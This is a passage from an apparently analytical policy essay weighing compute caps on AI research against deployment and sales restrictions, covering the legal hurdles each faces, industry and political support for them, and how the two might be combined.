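An R&D cap would restrict the labs that do the most research, whether or not they are cautious. The AI Futures Project also thinks rules about compute are harder to abuse than official judgments of risk, which a government could use to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since a federal court found in August that the government had retaliated against it. Calero's proposal to raise the cap for labs with a good safety case would reward careful labs, but it would again rely partly on officials' judgments of risk.

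### Public trust and the courts

People who promote a safety rule mainly to cut the labs' income, and hide that aim, risk the loss of trust that Borlaug's critics warned about. A court might also strike down the rule. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason for it appeared contrived. If an agency restricted medical AI in the name of patient safety, but its own documents showed that its real aim was to cut AI labs' income, a judge could reject the rule on similar grounds.

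Legislatures have more freedom than agencies. American courts generally uphold business laws that could plausibly serve a legitimate purpose, whatever the legislators' motives. Courts are stricter about laws that restrict speech, but how far that protects chatbot output is unsettled. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

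Campaigners can avoid the trust problem by backing only rules they would support even if frontier training continued unchanged, and by saying openly that they would also welcome a slowdown. But this limits which rules they can back. A ban on AI therapy is easy to defend as protection for patients, but it threatens only a tiny share of the labs' sales. Requiring approval for every step an AI agent takes would cut sales far more, but it is hard to justify for an agent that translates documents.

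Direct limits have legal problems too. The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could already require labs to slow down. A reader of the post replied that no existing law mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability limits, so an agency would have little authority to act. The reader added that Congress would be too slow.

Free speech is another obstacle, especially to a treaty that bans research. Byrne (2026), a lawyer, argues in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* that calls for an AI halt amount to calls for unprecedented government control over speech and publication. American courts have treated some computer code as speech. A limit on computing power would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing better algorithms, because it would apply regardless of what researchers write.

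An agreement among the labs to slow down could also face legal obstacles. Amodei says some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

### Who supports each approach

Deployment rules already have organized supporters, whereas few people outside AI have a comparable stake in the size of a training run. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI in their 2023 strike. Parents have sued chatbot companies over their children's deaths, and judges can hear such cases under existing liability law. Professional bodies have long controlled who may practice medicine or law. segyges, in *Some rough notes on AI policy*, argues that governments can reasonably stop companies from selling AI as a replacement for doctors and lawyers, because they already license those professions. Lorica,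 who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, also prefers to regulate AI sector by sector.

Support for direct limits has grown quickly inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter soon signed by more than 1,200 people, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

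The letter's signers are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them "don't want a pause." They want to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party verifying that every lab does. The letter also doesn't mention reducing sales, which would be hard for the signers to call for because their employers depend on that revenue.

Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives are driving a dangerous race, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company calling for restraint is winning. In November Amodei again rejected a pause and proposed legislation with five elements, including outside evaluators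 and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

The White House has shown less interest in binding limits. On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Lorica expected proposals to regulate the labs to get a more serious hearing if Democrats did well in the midterm elections. They did, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

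Both approaches have some public support. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. In November 2026, voters backed limits on building data centers. Neither result shows whether people would rather restrict the AI they use or the research behind it.

MIRI's treaty is furthest from adoption. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, though MIRI points out that a crisis could change this suddenly. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips, opening secure lines between officials and giving notice of large training runs. The United States and China have taken one such step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, but less so about domestic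 ones.

### Using both

A government could pass the rules that already have support and add research limits later. Early rules can help even if they do little by themselves. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* rates requiring labs to publish safety plans as only a minor gain, because most labs already publish them and would abandon them when they became inconvenient. But published plans let officials and the public push for better ones.

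An R&D cap would also close the largest gap in a sales restriction, because a lab already at its cap could not give its researchers the chips freed by lower sales. It would have to sell that capacity to someone else or leave it idle. But once a cap limits a lab's research, restricting its sales as well would slow it further only if the lab could no longer afford to use its whole allowance.

Lower sales would matter more when the cap ended, because a lab that had lost many customers would probably have fewer chips to switch back to research.
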